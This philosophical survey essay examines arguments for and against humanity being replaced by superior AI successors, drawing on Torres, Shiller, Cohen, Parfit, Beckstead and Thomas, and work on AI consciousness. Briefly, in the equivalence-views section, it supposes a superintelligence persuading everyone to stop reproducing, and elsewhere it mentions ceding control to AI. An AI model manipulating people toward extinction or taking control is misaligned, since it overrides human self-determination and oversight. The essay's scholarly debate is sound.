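Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and calls views on which human extinction is bad only insofar as the process is bad "equivalence views". Torres describes a superintelligence that uses good philosophical arguments to convince everyone to stop having children, so that the species fades away over about 120 years. If nobody was coerced and nobody suffered, nothing about this outcome would be bad on an equivalence view. Torres holds such a view, with some qualifications, and so has much less reason to object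 to Shiller's gentle replacement than to machines that kill us. However, Torres rejects pro-extinctionism and has some sympathy with the idea that losing humanity would be a further loss, beyond any harm in the process.

Some philosophers who hold equivalence views offer a different objection to replacement. Jan Narveson thought that we have no obligation to create happy people, because nobody is worse off if we don't. If the welfare of possible beings gives us no reason to create them, it doesn't matter whether there would be a thousand successors or 10^58. This denies the weighing premise completely, but it also means that the welfare of future people gives us no reason to keep humanity going. And it makes it hard to say what is wrong with ruining the climate for people who would not otherwise exist, which is why Shiller thinks that denying our obligations to the future is an extreme view.

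The last generation might not be as content as Shiller hopes. Torres argues that knowledge of imminent extinction could bring despair, since people in trouble usually comfort each other with the thought that it isn't the end of the world. Scheffler thinks that many of us would become detached from much of what gives our lives value. Shiller answers that the last humans will have artificial progeny to care about. If that isn't enough, his condition that the sacrifice be small isn't met, and his principle doesn't call for replacement. But vast enough successors could again outweigh a finite amount of despair, even among billions of people.

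### Humanity's survival

What Torres calls further-loss views differ from equivalence views in holding that being extinct is bad in addition to whatever happens on the way to extinction. Derek Parfit held that the difference between losing 99 per cent of humanity and losing all of it is far greater than the difference between peace and losing 99 per cent. Good enough successors would prevent most of the losses that Torres lists, so further-loss views support keeping humanity less than they seem to.

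Some philosophers worry that human extinction would leave important projects unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, but AI successors could complete them. Others think we may be the only moral agents in the universe. Hans Jonas argued that we must preserve the possibility of beings who can take responsibility for their actions, and successors with that capacity would preserve it. Successors could also maintain our museums, sing our songs and remember our dead. Parfit thought the worst thing about extinction was the loss of an immense future, which is a reason in favour of replacement if the successors' future would be better.

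An argument for humanity in particular needs more than these reasons, which concern what humans do or experience. Johann Frick has argued that humanity's survival has final value, beyond the welfare of future people. His view is the closest species-level counterpart to Cohen's bias, because it gives us reason to care that humanity continues even if a future without humans would contain just as much happiness.

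Frick's claim doesn't by itself contradict any of the three premises. Something like the town's statue can have final value and still be worth less than its replacement. To argue against replacement by vastly better successors, a defender would also have to claim either that the final value of survival can't be outweighed, which denies the finite premium, or that the successors' value can't be weighed against it at all.

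It is also unclear how much of humanity must survive to preserve its value. Shiller suggests that we could keep a token number of people in small communities, since the value of preserving a species probably doesn't depend on having more than a few members. Torres puts the smallest population that could sustain itself somewhere between 150 and 40,000. Even the higher figure is one person for every 200,000 alive today. If only the survival of the species has final value, a few villages would be enough to preserve it while artificial beings took everything else. Most people who want humanity to continue would find this inadequate. They must therefore value cities, nations and traditions as well as the species, and these are the kinds of existing things that Cohen had in mind.

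Calling the successors "human" doesn't help either, because Cohen's bias is toward particular things, which cease to exist whatever we call their replacements. Torres points out that Nick Bostrom defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill extend "human" to any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. On definitions like these, machines could kill every living person without causing human extinction. Sutton told Patel that it was up to us whether to count AIs as part of humanity. Patel answered that this wouldn't settle how we should feel about them, since the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed if we expected the next generation to be Nazis.

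### Taking humanity's side

In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought that if someone urged us to accept their verdict, we could reasonably ask whose side that person was on. In his view, even if the aliens are right about what would be best, humans may still have reason to favour their own kind. If so, impartial value does not always decide what we should do, and the weighing premise is false.

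Shiller is suspicious of such attachments because they resemble familiar biases toward our own sex or race. The comparison has some force, since people have defended many injustices as loyalty to their own kind. But we don't think every preference for one's own is a prejudice. A father who feeds his daughter before a stranger's child isn't claiming that she is a better child, and he would expect the stranger to feed their own child first. Someone who defends partiality toward humanity could likewise accept that artificial beings would have reason to favour one another.

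Partiality usually has limits. Even if a person may give her own interests ten or fifty times their impartial weight, a gain to others a thousand times larger still outweighs them. But those limits come from cases in which the others already exist and would suffer from her choice. If we decline to create AI successors, they will never exist to suffer from that choice. A couple who want to raise their own child don't have to justify themselves to the more gifted child someone else could have designed for them. This suggests that we might be justified in favoring our own interests much more strongly over those of merely possible beings than over those of actual strangers.

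The bias toward existing value may also work differently from a premium. Someone might feel about humanity as Maria does about her dog. They might think a successor's superiority is no reason to replace us, yet accept that we should take grave risks to prevent a terrible wrong. We can't express this attitude as a premium of any size. It is probably the most natural explanation for why people find the argument for replacement irrelevant.

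The drawback is that partiality gives reasons only to the people who have it. It gives an impartial observer no reason to prefer humanity, and it gives none to artificial beings, who may one day have some influence over the outcome. It also doesn't support Cohen's thesis, which is impersonal. A conservative who relies on partiality to save humanity has replaced the bias toward existing value with a different principle where the stakes are highest.

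### What people think about extinction

Shapiro doubts that even a sizeable minority would accept Faggella's idea. Evidence about how people view extinction is somewhat less straightforward. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Much of their research used a version of Parfit's comparison, in which participants considered no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. They then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

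Most people think that we should prevent human extinction. But in the basic version of one study, only about 23 per cent judged the difference between killing 80 per cent of people and killing everyone to be greater than the difference between killing no one and killing 80 per cent. That figure rose to about 47 per cent when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and to about 77 per cent when the survivors' descendants would live in a utopia. The researchers concluded that people tend to focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, and give more weight to the future when something draws their attention to it.

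The sterilisation result suggests that many people agree with Frick, against equivalence views, that humanity's end is a loss even when nobody dies early. The utopia result shows that people also care about how good the future would be, which is the consideration Shiller relies on. But the experiment described a human utopia, and participants who wanted it for our descendants might not want it for machines. A better test would offer people two equally good utopias, one human and one artificial, and then improve the artificial one until those who preferred the human one switched.

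Impressions from inside the AI industry cannot replace such a test. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) writes that many people she has met in San Francisco regard giving up control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One of them, who works at a large AI laboratory, told her that he did not prefer this outcome but saw no other option and feared that everyone might die. He was talking about who would govern. He accepted rule by machines as the lesser evil and did not suggest that their greater value would justify replacing us.

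## When the successors' value is uncertain

The argument from known superiority assumes that AI successors would be as good as their advocates claim, which nobody is in a position to know. The usual way to allow for doubt is to multiply the value the successors would have by the chance that they would have it. If p is that chance, x is humanity's value and y is the value claimed for the successors, the gain from replacement outweighs the bias only if

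p × y > x + Δ(x)

The right-hand side is not multiplied by anything, because replacement would certainly end humanity, whatever came afterwards.

Suppose we give humanity a premium of 900 per cent, so that successors must be more than ten times as good to justify replacing it. An advocate of replacement says that his successors would be a million times as good. We think there is a 1 per cent chance that he is right and a 99 per cent chance that they would have no value. Their expected value is still 10,000 times humanity's, which is 1,000 times the threshold. The premium would rule out replacement only if the chance were one in 100,000 or less, compared with one in a million without a premium. A premium that kept the town's statue in place for more than a century therefore makes only a tenfold difference here, and the advocate can offset it by claiming ten times as much value for his successors.

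The example leaves out the chance that the successors would be miserable. If there were also a 1 per cent chance of lives as bad as the good ones would be good, replacement would have no expected value. But if the chance of misery were only slightly lower, at 0.9 per cent, the expected value would still be 1,000 times humanity's.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Nick Bostrom has used the same kind of calculation to argue for protecting humanity. Tarsney (2018) reports in *Exceeding Expectations* that Bostrom estimated a future civilisation originating on Earth might support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. Bostrom concluded that even if this estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than a billion lives. The calculation doesn't depend on the civilisation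 being human, so an advocate of replacement could use it too.

Many people think it is a mistake to let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh everything else, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) explains why it is hard to say where the mistake lies. In one example, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every offer looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 swaps you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

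Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unwelcome features. *Reckless* theories recommend giving up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. *Timid* theories sometimes allow us to refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a benefit to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. The remaining theories deny that "better than" is transitive. A designer of AI successors could offer humanity a series of designs, each ten times as good as the last and slightly less likely to work.

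Some philosophers accept recklessness, which they also call fanaticism. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful artificial lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson thinks that refusing all such gambles has worse consequences than accepting them. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also argues that refusing them all is untenable. Wilkinson assumes that artificial lives would matter as much as ours if properly implemented, but he notes that his example requires only that this be possible. Scepticism about machine consciousness therefore doesn't defeat the argument for replacement unless the sceptic is certain that machines can't be conscious.

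Recklessness would make Cohen's bias useless even for statues. If a stranger asked for the town's statue and promised one worth 10^15 in return, a one-in-a-trillion chance that he was telling the truth would give the promise an expected value of 1,000. The old statue, with its premium, counts for only 13. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on very weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. Such a person would reject successors with a near-certain and enormous value in favor of a design that would almost surely fail but might produce infinitely many happy beings.

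### Three ways to resist, and their costs

One reply is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But a 1 per cent chance is not very small, since people sensibly insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. Even ignoring every chance below one in a million would add protection only against successors that their advocates claimed were more than ten million times as good. For any smaller claim, the premium already protects humanity when the chance is below one in a million.

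The rule also depends on how we describe the possibilities. We could divide the 1 per cent chance of good successors into 20,000 possible futures, each with a chance of one in two million, and then ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by grouping the best outcomes together, and likewise the worst, and ignoring only the extremes of the whole range, except to break ties. Their version still gives strange results near the cut-off, where a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one. Small chances also add up, as they did for the million towns that each put a statue at risk. Pruss (2022), who thinks this is the biggest objection, answers it by applying the rule to whole policies instead of single decisions.

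Another reply is that we should be averse to risk, which we can represent by giving less weight to each further unit of value. Suppose humanity counts as 1 without its premium and 10 with it, and successors have a 1 per cent chance of having value. If we compare the square roots of values, the successors must be 100,000 times as good as humanity without its premium, so the advocate's million-fold claim still succeeds. If we use cube roots, they must be ten million times as good, so that claim fails, but a larger one would succeed. Risk aversion blocks every such claim only if total weighted value has an upper limit.

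Beckstead and Thomas think that so much risk aversion is implausible. Suppose that ten billion extra years of happy life would bring you very close to the limit, and that you can choose between two gambles on a coin flip. The first gives you those ten billion years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives you 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. Because the additional happy years count for almost nothing, the extra second of misery could lead you to choose the first gamble.

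A limit on how valuable anything can be has a similar effect, and the limit can be looser when the successors' value is uncertain. With a 30 per cent premium and no uncertainty, a limit protects humanity from replacement only if nothing can be more than 1.3 times as good. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that the successors have any value, a limit of 130 times is enough, or 1,000 times under the tenfold requirement. Someone who thinks there is some limit, but has no idea where it is, therefore has more reason to resist replacement when the successors' value is uncertain.

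A drawback of limiting value is that the value of what we do here would depend on things we can't affect. If wonderful civilisations had already flourished in remote galaxies, the universe could be so close to its limit that our successors would add very little, but so would humanity's survival. Beckstead and Thomas add that limits on value don't prevent unlikely possibilities from determining which option is best. They describe a utopia whose historians have good evidence that the past was also happy but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the historians are right, the world is already so close to the limit that a modest benefit for everyone alive would hardly improve it. It might then be better to choose an option that benefits only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, than to give everyone the modest benefit.

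Doubt about ethics leads to the same difficulty as doubt about the successors. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the welfare of possible beings gives us no reason to create them, and 1 per cent sure that it counts in full. If she chooses whatever has the highest expected value across moral theories, her choice will depend on the unlikely theory. According to *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), choosing by the median of the theories' verdicts avoids this completely. But the median is insensitive to stakes, so a person who was 60 per cent sure that replacement would be a slight improvement and 40 per cent sure that it would be a catastrophe would have to support it.

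### Waiting

Replacement also differs from most gambles because we couldn't undo it. Suppose the town's statue is worth 10 and the new one is equally likely to be worth 30 or nothing. The new statue's expected value is 15, so a town with no bias would replace the old one if it had to decide today. If a test casting next year will settle the question, the town should wait. Half the time it will get a statue worth 30 and half the time it will keep the one worth 10, for an expected value of 20. Waiting is worth 5 more than replacing the statue now because melting is permanent. If the town could get the old statue back, it could make the exchange at once and reverse it if the new statue turned out to be worthless.

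A maximiser would wait too, so the reason for waiting is caution and not Cohen's bias. If the town knew that the new statue would be worth 12, it would have no reason to wait because it would have nothing to learn, but a premium of 3 would still count in favour of the old one.

How long to wait depends on how much is lost by waiting. Suppose that the AI successors would flourish for a million years, that each year of delay loses one of those years, and that at the end of the wait we'd know for certain whether they have value. In the example with a 1 per cent chance, a maximiser should be willing to wait up to about 99 years. Someone who requires a tenfold improvement should be willing to wait up to about 990, because she has more to lose if the successors turn out to be worthless. The bias therefore strengthens the case for caution, but there is a case for caution even without it.

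These figures overstate the case for waiting, since they assume that humanity survives in the meantime and that we eventually get an answer. Some forms of replacement are also reversible at first. If the population halved each generation, as Shiller's proposal would allow, about 61,000 people would remain after seventeen generations, which is still enough to sustain the species on the highest estimate Torres gives. People could therefore change their minds for about five hundred years, although they could not recover the cities, languages and institutions that had disappeared by then.

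### Whether the successors would be conscious

The most important thing to learn while waiting is whether AI successors would be conscious. If they had no experiences, it is doubtful that their lives could go well or badly for them, and most of the value their advocates expect would be missing.

Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 specialists in AI, philosophy and forecasting. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) gives their median estimate as a 20 per cent chance that someone will create digital minds by 2030. The Index also reports a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public, whose median estimates of the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 were between 25 and 30 per cent. These are opinions about a question that nobody knows how to test. They also concern only whether any AI will have experiences, and an advocate of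 replacement needs the successors to be much better than humanity as well. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the successors would be conscious, and a 5 per cent chance that conscious successors would be a million times as good as humanity, the chance of both is 1 per cent.

Some experts are much more sceptical. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes a comment that the chance of current methods leading to conscious or otherwise morally important AI is "exceedingly low, but it is not zero". Such an estimate may be a good reason to give AI welfare a low priority today, but it would not stop a reckless argument for replacement, which requires only that the chance be above zero.

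*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) assesses the evidence for AI consciousness by combining many indicators from different perspectives on consciousness. On balance, the evidence counts against consciousness in the large language models of 2024. But it is far weaker than the evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and from some perspectives it favours consciousness. Successors would presumably be very different from the models of 2024, so these results provide little direct evidence about whether they would be conscious.

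More capable AI systems won't necessarily settle whether successors have value, because experts disagree even about what consciousness depends on, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). Some indicators of consciousness overlap with features that general intelligence requires, so each generation of AI is likely to satisfy more of them. This should persuade someone who accepts the theories behind those indicators, but someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body could watch the same progress without changing her mind. Waiting helps only if we learn which theory is right, and the paper's framework is meant to show what evidence would bear on each.

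Consciousness may also not be necessary for welfare. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought that having real goals or desires is what matters. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) mentions the satisfaction of desires and cognitive sophistication as possible grounds for moral status. If this is right, successors without experiences could still have good lives, and the chance that they have value is higher than the chance that they are conscious. But an advocate would have to show that satisfying the desires of beings who feel nothing could be worth a million times as much as humanity.

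### Successors as a fallback

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) think that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent our extinction. If runaway climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, however, they propose that we could leave behind AI successors, humanoid robots that had learned to imitate us. They borrow the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a robot studies a sick girl so that it can take her place if she dies.

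Lavazza and Vilaça expect that such robots would probably not be conscious as we are. They argue that the robots would still preserve part of the value that extinction would destroy, because they would carry on human knowledge and might behave morally even without moral motives. The robots might also restart life from chemical components, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until conscious beings existed again. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), a reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, they describe this as instrumental value directed at an intrinsic value. On this view, the worth of unconscious successors depends largely on the chance that they would eventually produce conscious ones.

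Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, calls the proposal an "insurance policy" but questions how much value it would provide. He asks how many of us would want a much longer life if we spent the extra years unaware of anything, like a sleepwalker, even if we gained encyclopaedic knowledge or extraordinary skill at the piano. He also imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that keep advancing science and culture with no conscious observer. He doubts that this world would have significant value, and thinks the reasons to create successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

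Erler's examples are persuasive about a world that stays unconscious for ever. They are less persuasive against successors who might restart conscious life, since even unconscious beings would be useful if they could bring about conscious ones. In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça accept that an AI which merely carried out orders would not preserve the value that human beings have. They want successors oriented towards creating new forms of life that can become conscious.

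Cohen's bias gives little reason to reject this fallback. If humanity will disappear whatever we do, we lose its value and its premium whether or not we create successors, so neither affects the choice. Even a small chance that the successors would have modest value could then justify making them. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects to Torres's association of the original paper with "digital eugenics", because the paper advocates neither human extinction nor the replacement of humanity by superior descendants.

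The premium matters again if preparing the fallback makes extinction more likely. Erler suggests that we might better spend the effort on preventing extinction, and Lavazza and Vilaça answer that we can do both. But they note that successors would have to be ready before a sudden catastrophe, so the preparations would compete for resources while humanity could still be saved. Suppose the fallback would preserve 1 per cent of humanity's value and we have a 10 per cent chance of needing it. Its expected value is then 1,000 on the scale where humanity is worth 1,000,000. A maximiser should reject it if diverting the resources would raise the risk of extinction by more than about one in 1,000. With a premium of 900 per cent, the limit is about one in 10,000.
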